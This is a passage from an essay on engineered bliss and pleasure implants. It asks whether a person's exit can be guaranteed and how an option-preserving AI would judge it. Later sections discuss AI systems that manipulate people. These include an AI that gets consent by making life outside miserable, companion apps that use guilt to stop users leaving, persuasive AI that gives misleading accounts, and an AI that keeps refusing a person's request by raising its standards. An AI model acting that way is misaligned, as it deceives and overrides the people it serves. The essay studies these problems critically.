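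Wanting and liking can also diverge over time. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that drugs make the wanting system of some vulnerable people oversensitive for a long time, so that they want the drug more without liking it more. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, suspect that the classic pleasure electrodes may not produce pleasure after all. If they are right, Olds and Milner's rats may have kept pressing their levers without much enjoying the stimulation.

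Bliss that raised only liking would be comparatively easy to leave. A woman in it might well prefer to stay, because she would lose a pleasure by going home, but she could leave if her child fell ill. If the device raised wanting, she would feel pulled back to it even when she had a better reason to leave and even if the pleasure had gone. If her wanting system stayed oversensitive, the pull would continue after someone had switched the device off.

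Heitzig and Potham's measure doesn't account for pleasure, but an AI that used it would still permit a bliss that raised only liking much more readily than one that raised wanting, because people with a goal outside would be more likely to leave. Unfortunately, a bliss that raises wanting may be easier to build, since the wanting system is larger and sturdier than the hotspots for liking. Even a bliss that raised only liking at first might not stay harmless, because people learn to want what they have liked.

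*How Happy Is Too Happy?*, a 2012 article by the German neurologist Matthis Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, describes a gentler case. A 33-year-old man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. According to Nautilus, when he needed a new battery, Synofzik tried different voltages while the man rated his happiness and anxiety out of 10. At one volt, his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At four volts, his happiness was 10 and his anxiety had gone. Five volts felt "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They settled on three volts, which left both at fairly normal levels.

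The next day he asked for a higher setting, because he wanted to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He and his colleagues wrote that doctors needn't go beyond established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants them to, and that patients don't decide how to set a pacemaker either. They didn't think raising someone's happiness with a stimulator was necessarily unethical, but they found no good evidence that it would benefit the person and thought it very expensive. The man went home on three volts. He eventually stopped coming to check-ups, and his doctors lost track of him.

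In Pugh's terms, the patient's happiness was about as reversible as it could be, since it rose and fell within minutes as the doctor changed a setting. But he was at three volts and feeling fine when he asked for more, so something had outlasted the state. His request is equally consistent with a craving and with a sensible preference, formed by a man who had been anxious for years and had just found out what it was like not to be.

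The early human work on pleasure electrodes would be more useful if its source, the psychiatrist Robert Heath, were more reliable. According to *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000), the research at Heath's university began in 1950, lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients. In one experiment, which Heath's group published in 1963, a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia had electrodes in eight brain structures and a lever and a button that sent current through them. Koivuniemi and Otto note that the report includes no statement that he consented or understood what the experiment was for.

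Heath later tried to use pleasurable stimulation to make a 24-year-old gay man with chronic suicidal depression have sex with a female prostitute. Mind Hacks describes this as a notorious episode in the history of conversion therapy. It is weak evidence that stimulation can redirect desire, because it involved a single patient who depended on the doctor judging the result. Heath's judgement was also poor in other matters. He claimed to have found a substance, taraxein, that caused signs of schizophrenia in healthy volunteers. *The search for an endogenous schizogen* (Baumeister, 2011) recounts how other researchers rigorously tried and failed to confirm this, and how Heath went on defending it for four decades. His descriptions of what his patients felt and wanted need independent support before anyone relies on them.

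Better-documented treatments have changed people's motives by accident. Koivuniemi and Otto discuss a man whose doctors stimulated his nucleus accumbens to treat anxiety. His anxiety stayed the same, but he became much less dependent on alcohol. A woman whose stimulator did little for her depression stopped having symptoms of anorexia. A review of Frank's book on the subject in The New York Review of Books mentions reports of thrifty people who became pathological gamblers. Someone who came out of bliss might therefore have lost both a love of music and a drinking problem, and she would probably want a designer to restore only the first.

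### What she should remember

Memory raises a problem that better engineering wouldn't solve. If someone erases a woman's memory of bliss as she leaves, she returns much as she was, but she has learned nothing. Her reasons for asking for bliss remain, so she will probably ask again, and she could repeat the trial many times, believing each was her first. If she keeps the memory, she can learn from it, but she doesn't return to her earlier state.

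Keeping the memory is the smaller difficulty. A person who returns from ten years abroad has changed too, but she can still come home. To have her options back, she needs to be able to take up the lives that were open to her before, and she can do that with a memory her earlier self lacked. But the memory may spoil those lives. Gómez-Emilsson writes that going back to ordinary life after feeling "truly alive" can feel like a sort of death. A short time at four volts was enough to make Synofzik's patient ask for more.

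One option would be to remove a person's memory of how bliss felt but keep her memory of the facts. She would know that she had spent a year in bliss and had wanted to stay, as if she had read it in a diary. But her own stay would then teach her little more than a stranger's testimony, which she could have had without going in. A memory that preserves something of what bliss was like is informative, and probably tempting for the same reason. Ordinary forgetting is a partial compromise, since people often remember that an experience was wonderful long after they can no longer recall the feeling. But it works slowly, and nobody can make it stop at the right point.

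All of this assumes a control over memory that doctors don't have. The existing evidence is about strengthening memories. *Deep-brain stimulation of the human nucleus accumbens-medial septum enhances memory formation* (Strange, Treu and colleagues, 2024) reports that stimulating a region that includes part of the reward system improved memory. Another team stimulated a man's hypothalamus to treat obesity. He had a flashback during the operation, and stimulation at a lower current improved his verbal memory. If bliss worked through the same regions, it might leave an unusually strong memory.

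Erasure would also be crude after a long stay. Someone with an implant might raise two children in bliss, and a treatment that removed her memories of bliss would also remove her memories of the children's early years. An option-preserving AI could still favor erasure. If the memory of bliss left her unable to pursue anything else, removing it would raise her power by Heitzig and Potham's measure, which doesn't count knowledge of her own past as valuable. A designer would have to forbid erasure separately, or at least require her consent after she had left bliss, when she knew what she would be giving up.

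### The life around her

No device can restore the years a person spends in a modified state. A woman who enters at thirty and leaves at sixty can't have the career or the children she might have had at forty, and losing the social place she would have returned to makes this worse. Pugh sets aside as trivial the point that a treatment, once given, will always have happened, but that point matters when the stay is long.

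Someone whose modification is reversed may struggle to return to ordinary life even if their home, health and friends are all still there. Pugh describes the "burden of normality", the difficulty some patients have after successful treatment for a long illness. Their lives had centred on the illness, and its absence can upset their relationships and values. Someone who had arranged thirty years of their life around bliss might find its absence just as hard to live with.

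If each of the five things had an independent 90% chance of coming back, all five would come back only 59% of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, because a longer stay in bliss makes nearly all five harder to reverse. The failures are therefore more likely to occur together, in the people who have been in bliss longest.

### A proposal for bliss that people don't get stuck in

Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, has tried to design wireheading that avoids these traps. He divides euphoria into three kinds: fast, like the excitement of stimulants; slow, like the relaxation of opioids; and spiritual, which concerns a person's view of life as a whole. He thinks people go wrong when they pursue one kind alone. Fast euphoria in particular fixes their attention on the present, until they identify with the current moment and stop caring about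 their future selves.

His remedy is to rewire the feedback so that each kind of euphoria would temporarily dull a person's response to itself and make a different kind easier to reach. She would then always have a reason to move on. He imagines two people, Link and Leona, who are energetic in the morning, creative and spiritual in the afternoon and deeply relaxed at night. They keep their friends and jobs. The traits he says such people should have include the ability to get out of fixed states, such as loops of thought.

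No one has tested any of this. Gómez-Emilsson draws on his own survey of drug effects and on mood reports from hundreds of thousands of users of a social network, who chose from 176 words to describe how they felt. Words such as "blessed" and "loved" tended to predict long spells of positive emotion. These data describe how moods follow one another in people with unmodified brains, so they can't establish that anyone could engineer the sequence. He expects the work to take billions of dollars and a very large number of researchers.

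The proposal does best at preserving the circumstances a person would return to. Link and Leona stay in the shared world and earn a living there, so they keep most of what they had. Their memories also stay intact, and the proposal is firm that wireheading shouldn't end learning. It aims to replace the brain's tolerance and withdrawal with feedback that produces no craving, but acknowledges that nobody could control the existing mechanisms as of 2020.

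The device is the biggest obstacle to reversal here, since he describes Link and Leona as genetically engineered and a person can't switch off her genes as she could an electrode. Her motives are also a problem, because she can easily leave each kind of euphoria, but only for another, and nothing in the design gives her a reason to leave the cycle altogether. If ordinary life is duller than all three, she may never want to. An AI that counted the three euphorias as separate states might mistake her movement among them for freedom.

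Still, an option-preserving AI would have much less reason to oppose Leona's life than a life in a tank, because she can still do most of what other people do. If Gómez-Emilsson's design worked, it might remove the conflict with the AI for people who want to be happy without giving up the rest of their lives. But the woman who asks for permanent bliss may want to stop working, choosing and moving on, and if so, she would have to settle for something she didn't ask for.

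### Restoring someone who objects

A person in bliss may object to all of this and ask to be left as she is. Whether to honor that request depends partly on the authority of her earlier self, who may have arranged for her return, and partly on what someone would have to do to bring her back, which differs among the five things.

Under the definition Koivuniemi and Otto propose for deep brain stimulation, mind control occurs when someone intentionally changes a person's behaviour by directly stimulating her brain without her consent. Giving bliss to a woman who asked for it isn't mind control by this definition. Stimulating her brain to revive her old wish to leave, while she protested, would be, unless the consent she gave years ago still counted. Switching off her device falls outside the definition because it only stops the stimulation.

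That difference also matters morally. A doctor may refuse to increase a patient's current, as Synofzik did, without having any authority over the stimulation the patient already receives. Switching off a stimulator that someone wants to keep on needs a much stronger justification, and putting new motives into her brain needs a stronger one still, even if they are copies of motives she once had.

Switching off the current will be enough if her motives depended on it. Once she is back at baseline, she can say whether she wants any other help, and a doctor can act on her answer. But years of bliss may have changed her so much that her old wishes don't return by themselves. She would then refuse restoration with the current off as well as on. To restore those wishes, someone would have to modify a competent woman against her will to make her resemble a person she no longer wanted to be. Heitzig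 and Potham's AI would probably leave her alone, since it doesn't take the loss of a wish into account.

The same AI would have a strong reason to restore the man who wants to see his daughter but can't act on the wish, even if he protested when someone tried to turn off the current. In his case, the AI has a better claim to be acting for him, because he still has a wish that restoring him would serve, and he could say afterward whether the AI had been right.

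## When a guaranteed exit can be used

A guaranteed exit would give the AI fewer of these decisions to make. It could let people stay in bliss, as long as anyone who asked to leave could do so. Political theorists have debated a similar guarantee for decades. Liberal states contain religious and cultural groups that restrict their own members, and a right to leave seems to protect those members without letting the state decide how the group lives.

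### Whether freedom to leave is enough

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas gives the right of exit more weight than most. He pictures a free society as an archipelago of communities, each with its own authority, in a sea of mutual toleration. A community needn't value freedom, but it must not stop its members from leaving. *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (Fagan, 2006) quotes him as calling this "the individual's only fundamental right", since every other right either derives from it or is granted by the community.

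For Kukathas, it is enough that members acquiesce in their way of life; they need not have chosen it after careful thought. Many cultures place little value on personal autonomy, and he thinks that even in those that prize it, people come to many of their most cherished activities by whim or accident. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh places this position between that of liberals who ask little more of minority groups than civility and that of Will Kymlicka, who wants the groups to organize themselves along liberal lines.

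*Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) describes an "exit right solution", under which the state may intervene only where a group restricts its members' right to leave. An AI that followed the same rule would protect people's ability to leave bliss but would not otherwise intervene.

Susan Moller Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, replied that people may acquiesce because they are powerless or because they were raised to believe they are inferior. Kukathas warns that a group's elite may not speak for its other members, and Okin asks why he forgets this when he tells the state to leave the group alone. For example, he would have the state annul a forced marriage if the bride appealed, but her family has many ways to make appealing extremely difficult.

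Okin also describes Ultra-Orthodox schools in Israel, where boys learn almost nothing secular beyond some elementary arithmetic. Even defenders of state support for these schools accept that the boys have a right to leave the community. But a boy prepared only for religious study can do little with that right. Okin developed this argument further in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), claiming that girls and women often lack the capacities they would need to leave, so a formal right doesn't make them free to go.

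Kukathas considers such capacities irrelevant. "A person's preferences have no bearing on whether or not he is free," he writes, because freedom means being able to act on whatever preferences one has. Heitzig and Potham's measure is similar. Bliss has removed the woman's wish to leave, but the measure still counts her exit in full because she would use it if she wanted to. Okin's objection doesn't fit her perfectly, since she entered bliss as an adult and once had the capacities that a sheltered child never develops. But bliss might take them away faster than any upbringing could.

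### What leaving takes

Fagan distinguishes having a right to leave from being able to exercise it, and describes three ways a culture can hold people back. It can forbid what they want to do. It can allow the choice but attach a penalty, such as banishment. Or it can shape them so thoroughly that leaving would mean losing their sense of who they are. He thinks defenders of exit rights have an answer to prohibitions and penalties but overlook the threat to identity.

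Fagan's main example comes from Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindustani women in the Netherlands. An abused wife has the same legal right to divorce as any other Dutch resident, but she may have grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that only marriage makes her a mature woman. Her parents may refuse to take her back because of the disgrace. Fagan asks what such a woman would be leaving for: "exit into what?" He accepts that many people leave restrictive communities and thrive. His argument requires only that some people find leaving far harder than others, for reasons that a legal right doesn't remove, and not that culture determines anyone's whole identity.

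Based on these arguments, an exit seems to be effective only if a person knows that she can leave, is able to want to leave, can carry it through, can bear the losses that leaving would bring, and has somewhere to go.

Someone with a pleasure implant can easily meet the condition of knowing about the exit, because she still lives in the shared world and can read the instructions, but the user of Nozick's 1989 machine has forgotten that she entered it. A designer could put a visible exit inside the machine, but a user who understood it would also learn that her friends were simulated, which might ruin the bliss. The designer could instead have the machine respond to anything that sounded like a sincere wish to stop. Someone would then have to decide whether a user who told her simulated husband "I can't go on like this" wanted to leave the machine or only the marriage.

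A person can be able to want to leave even if she doesn't want to now, as long as she would want to if she had a good reason. But she has to learn of that reason. A woman in a tank can't respond to her child's illness if nobody tells her about it. A guaranteed exit should therefore come with a guarantee of news, perhaps based on a list of events she draws up before entering. The list would have gaps. For example, if she writes it before she has children, she might not think to include the illness of a sister's child whom she will later love.

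A person may know about the exit and want to use it but still fail to complete the request, like the man who can't hold the thought of his daughter long enough to press the button. The difficulty could also be physical, if years in a tank had left someone unable to walk or speak.

Theorists disagree about whether the losses a person faces on leaving a group affect her freedom. Kukathas holds that a large loss may influence her decision but doesn't make her less free to leave. Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), thought it depended on the kind of loss. Some losses are intrinsic to leaving, such as the loss of a church's sacraments. Others arise because former companions exercise their own right to avoid her. In his view, a group may not add external losses, such as getting her fired from an unrelated job.

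Under Barry's distinction, losing the pleasure would be an intrinsic cost of leaving bliss. Losing friends who stay inside would be a cost of association, which nobody could remove without forcing them to come out too. An exit fee would be an external cost, as would withdrawal symptoms that a manufacturer could have made milder. Property is harder to classify. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite colony, which held all its goods in common, had no claim to a share of its assets. Someone who had sold her house to pay for bliss could likewise be free to leave but have nowhere to live. An AI could protect her by setting aside enough of her money for a new start before she went in.

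### A life to go back to

Some proposals for societies run by powerful machines include an "opt-out" button, which would let anyone keep or return to the old way of life. The aim is that nobody ends up worse off than before the machines arrived. One version reserves Earth for ordinary lives and sends people who want something stranger to distant stars. Another gives every citizen a button for changing the AI itself. If about half press it, the AI steps aside while people redesign it. People also check once a year that they can still manage without the AI.

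The yearly check makes sense for bliss, because an exit that nobody has used for thirty years may no longer work. But the exit button can preserve only a person's right to return to her old life. That life consisted largely of other people, and if they have gone into bliss too, pressing her button won't bring them back.

Machines could maintain the houses, run the hospital and perhaps even simulate the neighbours. That would satisfy some people, but others say they value physical reality and real company, so even a perfect simulation of a village would not be enough for them. Under one proposal for a world of switchable lives, anyone who wanted to relive an old world would have to find real people willing to join in, and would probably have to offer them favours if that world was grim.

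Ordinary life could also disappear even though nearly everyone would have preferred to keep it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how a crowd's behaviour can depend on how many others each person waits for before joining in. Suppose a town has a hundred residents. One will enter bliss whatever happens, another will enter once one person has gone, another once two have gone, and so on. All hundred end up in bliss, although ninety-nine would have stayed if nobody else had left. If the person waiting for one departure had waited for two instead, only one resident would have gone.

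An option-preserving AI might not slow this process. In the junction example, suppose that departures reduce the eight outcomes of ordinary life to two. Heitzig and Potham's measure, with a discount of 0.99 per step, then falls from 3.14 bits to 1.57 for a person at the junction. It falls less, from 3.27 to 1.96, for a person in bliss who would leave as soon as she had a reason, because she can still stay where she is. Before the departures, the AI prefers bliss to ordinary life only if people with outside goals have at least a 16% chance of leaving at each step; afterwards, 4% is enough. The AI would therefore accept a worse exit as the world outside emptied, unless it also counted the effect of each departure on the people left behind.

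Staggered breaks would help a little. If 10,000 people each spent one month in every 24 outside bliss, about 400 of them would be outside at any time, enough to keep some shops and a choir going. But they would be recovering from bliss and deciding whether to go back, so they might make poor neighbours. Paying some people to live ordinary lives would be more reliable, though most people hope to return to friends who aren't there for the money.

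Children complicate the opt-out button further. Its supporters sometimes accept that it would allow strict religious homeschooling in the year 3000, since some parents would choose that life. But the children would not have chosen it, and critics reply that children have a right to learn what the rest of the world knows. A protected region of ordinary life would therefore need its own exit, and Okin's question about the schools would apply to people born there.

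### Who explains what is outside

In *Friendship Is Optimal*, a story published online in 2012, an AI tries to move people into a simulated paradise but needs their consent. It gets consent from almost everyone, without breaking that rule, by learning what will persuade each person and letting life outside become miserable. An AI in charge of an exit could use similar methods to keep people from leaving.

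The operator of the exit is likely to have a stake in who uses it. A company that sells bliss loses a customer when someone leaves. A government might find people in bliss cheaper to look after than people who have just come out. Even an option-preserving AI is not always neutral. But the person in bliss depends on the operator for information about life outside. Forbidding the operator to discuss her choice would leave her ignorant, so she needs it to advise her without manipulating her.

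The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in May 2026 that nobody has a sound definition of the difference. His essay, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, comes out of his attempts to design an AI with motives loosely based on human social ones. One motive would be for people to feel pleasure. Alone, it might lead the AI to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Another would be to respect people's preferences and follow social norms. Byrnes fears that the first motive would eventually win, because the AI could obey every norm while gradually shifting the norms towards bliss. He isn't sure that this would happen. If it did, the AI could release everyone who asked to leave while making sure that people eventually stopped asking.

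According to Byrnes, people ordinarily judge manipulation by tracing an action back to somebody's free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we treat the result as Bob's doing. This treats the will as uncaused, although hunger, upbringing and yesterday's conversation all affect what people want. The better an AI can predict those effects, the less this test constrains it. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like how it turns out and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes adds that they should judge it beforehand, since a brainwashed person is by definition pleased with the result.

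Byrnes then considers several replacements. One is a stopgap from Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, who suggested that an AI should avoid making a person's values differ from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied in the comments that he meant ultimate values, not plans. On this reading, the AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, but it shouldn't tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs to make them care more about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection, though he still doesn't know how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

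Harms's test gives an awkward result in bliss. If the AI does nothing, the woman inside keeps whatever values bliss has given her, so reminding her vividly of her old life would count as tampering, while saying nothing would be safe. The test could instead start from the values she had before she entered, but that would give her earlier self authority over her present one, which was the issue in the dispute about Margo.

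Another idea is that the AI should inform people without caring what they decide. Byrnes sees a lot in its favour, but he thinks an AI can't explain something new and difficult well unless it cares whether the listener understands. A commenter suggested that the AI could aim for the listener to understand the evidence fully while remaining indifferent to what they conclude. This looks fairly workable for a decision about bliss, since a reviewer could check that a woman knows how long withdrawal lasts and who is waiting for her. The AI would still choose which facts to mention first and how long to spend on each, and those choices might affect her decision.

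Jacob Cannell, whose essay on empowerment Byrnes had criticized, also replied. He wrote that people can be empowered and still be manipulated, and that an AI working for human empowerment could find that manipulating people was the best way to increase their long-term potential. He thinks any approach to AI safety must deal with this trade-off, much as parents do. An AI of the kind he proposes could therefore have a reason to talk people out of bliss by whatever method worked.

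Some commenters thought people could manage without a definition. One suggested telling an obedient AI not to do anything you would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases. The same commenter thought that if an honest, obedient AI talks you into wanting hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, you probably do like hedonium a lot. Another objected that the AI could steer you away from asking the question that would expose it. Even if the AI hid nothing, whether you really liked hedonium would depend on whether the conversation had revealed a preference or created one, and Byrnes says nobody can define that distinction.

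Abram Demski proposed asking whether a change of mind is legitimate. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate. Demski suggests training a fast AI to predict where a slower, trusted process of reflection would lead. He admits that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question, and expects the answer to be as complicated as human values. A person could at least write down, before entering bliss, which changes of mind she would accept. She might decide to trust a preference for bliss that lasted through three months at home, but not one that appeared during her first hour inside.

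Another proposal, which a commenter reconstructed from work at the Alignment Research Center, would have the AI consult a person's many possible future selves. The AI would act only if the selves that might result from all of its available actions approved on the whole, after getting honest answers to their questions. Suppose it could describe the outside world to a woman in ten ways, nine of which would lead her to go home and one to stay. The self that stayed might be delighted, but the other nine could veto that description. However, the result depends on how the AI counts its possible actions. If it could find a hundred variations on the description that led her to stay, the vote might go the other way.

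### Goodbyes and persuasion

Some commercial AI systems already try to influence users who are leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied apps that offer users an artificial friend or partner. They had a language model play the user, chat for a while and then say goodbye, and collected 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. More than a third of the apps' replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or hinted at something she would miss. Others ignored the goodbye or described the companion physically holding the user back. One app, designed for well-being, used none of these tactics, so the behaviour is avoidable.

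The researchers also tested the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. After people said goodbye, manipulative replies increased their activity by up to 14 times compared with a neutral farewell. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. Many replied only to object. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

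These were short chats, and staying to send a few more messages is very different from staying in bliss for another year. The resentment the researchers found gives companies some reason not to pressure people to stay, but a person in bliss may be unable to feel resentment. A company could then pressure her to stay without making her more eager to leave.

The companion apps used crude tactics, but an AI could also keep people in by arguing well. In a June preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The AI systems therefore affected what people did as well as what they said they believed.

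An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), suggests how such persuasion works. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political questions with 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A rule against using guilt and flattery on someone deciding whether to leave bliss would therefore miss other ways an AI could persuade them to stay, such as giving a calm, detailed and slightly misleading account of the housing market.

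Neither study involved people in a deep hedonic state, and political views and small donations are much easier to shift than a plan for the rest of one's life. But a person in bliss would hear from the same AI for years, and possibly from no one else.

### Protecting the exit

China has begun to regulate how people leave services of this kind. Its rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published for comment in December 2025 required providers of emotional companionship to offer a convenient way out and not to obstruct users who chose to leave. The service had to stop promptly when a user asked to leave by pressing a button or using a keyword. It also had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

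Those provisions would have outlawed many of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, but they mainly help people who already want to leave. The draft would also have required providers to assess how dependent their users had become and to intervene in cases of addiction. This comes closer to protecting users' ability to want to leave, but it gives the job to the companies that profit from their dependence.

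An independent keeper, either a person or a separate AI, would avoid this conflict of interest. The keeper would have their own line to the person in bliss and their own way to switch it off. They could test the exit as the researchers tested the apps, by sending in volunteers who ask to leave and recording what happens. A human keeper's pay shouldn't depend on how many people stay or go, so it might come from a fund that each person pays into on entering. An AI keeper should come from a different developer, because two copies of the same system could share a fault. Independence would remove the most obvious motive to mislead people, but it wouldn't solve Byrnes's problem, since a keeper with no stake in the answer still has to decide what to tell them.

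The keeper also needs a rule for what counts as a request. Suppose the man who wants to see his daughter has a 1% chance each day of holding the thought long enough to ask to leave. If one request is enough, he has a 97% chance of getting out within a year. If he must repeat the request the next day to confirm it, which seems like a harmless precaution, his chance falls below 4%.

If the keeper opens the door at a single request, some people will leave by mistake. A woman with a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of asking to leave when she doesn't mean it has a 52% chance of doing so at least once in two years. She would lose some bliss and might go through withdrawal for nothing. But if she can easily return, this mistake is much less serious than keeping her in when she wants to leave. Heitzig and Potham's result about confirming orders concerned orders that can't be undone, but leaving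 bliss can be undone as long as the keeper will readmit her. The keeper could open the door at once and ask her to confirm after she had come out.

The single-request rule doesn't help a person who never asks to leave. Scheduled removal would bring everyone out at fixed times, including people who had forgotten the exit existed or could no longer form the wish to use it. A persuasive doorkeeper would also have less influence, because leaving wouldn't depend on a decision by the person inside. The doorkeeper could combine the two rules, so that people came out at the scheduled time or when they asked, whichever was earlier.

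The burden of scheduled removal falls on the people who are happiest where they are. They would go through withdrawal every time to be offered a choice they might always make the same way. Scheduled removal also brings people out even if they have nothing to return to, so somebody would still have to maintain the town. For the woman who has stopped caring about anything outside, it is the only one of these safeguards likely to get her out, but it would do so by ending a state she had given no sign of wanting to leave.

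## Whether people may give up the way back

Suppose a woman has done everything the compromises require. She took a trial, went home for three months and still wanted bliss. For ten years, she has come out for every review, recovered to her baseline state, heard an honest account of the life she could have outside and chosen to return to bliss. She now asks for a waiver, under which the AI would remove the exit and never bring her out again.

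If the AI refuses, it overrides a choice made by someone about as well informed as a person can be. If it agrees, it allows the permanent bliss it had a reason to prevent, after a ten-year delay. The exit and the reviews avoided this conflict by keeping her options open, but she is now asking to give up those options.

Oddly, an AI that used Heitzig and Potham's measure and looked ahead would grant the right to a waiver most readily to people who were never going to use it, as with the means of self-harm. In the junction example, a person in bliss who would leave readily if she had a reason has 3.27 bits of power. If sealed bliss counts as a separate state and she can enter it at the next step, she can reach one more goal, and her power rises to 3.41 bits. If she enters it, her power falls to 0.

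Heitzig and Potham also mention that a designer could use their measure as a limit instead of a target. The AI would pursue some other aim, such as doing what she asked, provided her long-term power never fell below its starting level. That AI would refuse every waiver, however well she had prepared. Heitzig and Potham defend their strong protection of the least powerful people by appealing to minimal individual rights. But people can usually waive their rights, and the formula has no term for a waiver.

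### Selling oneself

The most famous case of this kind is a contract to become a slave, which John Stuart Mill discussed in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought society should leave people alone in matters that concern only themselves, yet he approved of the rule that such a contract is void. He wrote that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free."

Mill argues in part that we let people choose for themselves because a voluntary choice suggests that they find what they chose desirable, or at least endurable. Someone who stays in a job he could leave gives that evidence every day, while someone who sells himself into slavery gives it only once, when he signs the contract. Similarly, a woman who stays in bliss when she could leave gives others some reason to think it suits her, and they would lose that reason if she could no longer leave. But if bliss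 makes people want to stay whether or not it is good for them, her staying is poor evidence even when she can leave. Mill's argument would then count against bliss with an exit almost as much as against bliss without one.

Mill also argued that a person who sells himself defeats the purpose of letting him decide, since he gives up all later use of his liberty. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote about Margo) pointed out that this appeal to future autonomy could justify much more paternalism than one might expect. A heavy smoker, for example, also gives up much future freedom. Mill accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to limit their freedom, and he objected only to their giving it up altogether. His objection applies to permanent bliss if it closes nearly all of a person's options.

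But a slave has a master to obey, and a court that enforced the slave's contract would be helping the master hold him after he had changed his mind. Nobody gives orders to a woman in sealed bliss, and she may never change her mind. The comparison fits better if a company controls the current in her brain, because the company then has a master's power over her, even if it never abuses that power.

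The legal remedy for slavery contracts is also milder than a ban on bliss. Voiding the contract doesn't stop a man from serving his neighbour for life, but it means the neighbour can't force him to stay. Applied to bliss, the same rule would let the woman leave whenever she asked or stay as long as she liked, and would give no reason to wake her every two years. So the comparison with slavery supports a guaranteed exit on request but not scheduled removal.

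An AI might try to escape the dilemma by treating her waiver as void in this sense. It would decline to remove the exit but wouldn't stop her from hiring someone else to do it. This works if someone else is available, but if the AI runs the only equipment, declining has the same effect as preventing her.

Wilhelm von Humboldt, whom Mill cites with approval, thought that engagements involving personal relations or services should bind people only for a limited time. A Humboldtian AI could offer the woman a five-year waiver and consider another when it ran out. Mill suspected that no engagement, except those about money, should be completely impossible to retract. He added that Humboldt had overlooked the other people who build their plans on a promise, such as the children of a marriage. Similarly, a mother might be wrong to enter bliss at all. But Mill didn't think such obligations should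 make much difference to a person's legal freedom, and Humboldt thought they should make none.

### How voluntary the choice must be

The philosopher Joel Feinberg would have been more open to her request. He held that people are sovereign over their own lives and may give up some or all of their future freedom. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Richard Arneson (1980) quotes Feinberg's early view that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when it must step in briefly to find out whether it is. Trials and reviews serve this second purpose, but Feinberg's view doesn't authorize the AI to keep refusing once it has found that her choice is voluntary.

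Feinberg later refined this in *Harm to Self* (1986). Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), explains that a choice must be voluntary *enough*, and that the standard is higher when the possible harm is larger or harder to reverse. A choice falls short if the person acts under duress, is mistaken about a relevant fact, reasons badly, hasn't thought carefully or is in an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking. The choice to remove the exit from bliss would need to meet a very high standard, but the woman has addressed these problems. She has tried bliss, decided at baseline, heard the facts and given the same answer for ten years.

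Feinberg was more cautious about slavery itself. He thought a state could reasonably refuse to recognize any slavery contract, because checking that the slave had really consented would be costly and unreliable, and a mistake would be terrible. An AI could refuse to recognize waivers for the same reason. But this argument depends on how good the tests of consent are, so it weakens as they improve, and an AI that ran good tests would eventually be unable to rely on it.

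The AI could instead keep raising the standard for a voluntary choice. After each review it might find another doubt, such as a belief she hadn't fully examined, and ask her to come back in two years. An AI that did this indefinitely would be refusing her request while claiming to respect voluntary choices. Arneson warns that a standard high enough to guarantee good choices would trivialize Feinberg's position, which was supposed to protect bad choices as well as good ones.

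Arneson had once defended an even stricter ban on paternalism than Feinberg's, but by 2005 he had concluded that the principled arguments against paternalism fail. He argues that any right covers trivial cases as well as serious ones. A man who has fallen from a tall building has a right not to be shot on the way down, but the shot would shorten his life by only a couple of seconds. Similarly, a seat-belt law barely reduces a driver's control over her life, while a theocracy that dictates how she lives takes away nearly all of it. Arneson thinks it is fanatical to insist on the right when the interference is slight and the person has an enormous amount to lose.

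This argument strongly supports the guaranteed exit. Keeping an exit that a woman never uses interferes with her about as little as any measure could, and she could lose decades if she is wrong about bliss. The argument gives less support to bringing her out for a month every two years, which she would certainly notice.

Arneson also denies that predicted gratitude makes an interference less paternalistic. He imagines young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older smokers tend to regret it. On Feinberg's view, their present choice stands, since a person's present self has authority over her future. So the AI could not justify keeping a person's exit open by predicting that she would be glad of it in twenty years, nor could she answer the AI's objections by predicting that she would still be happy.

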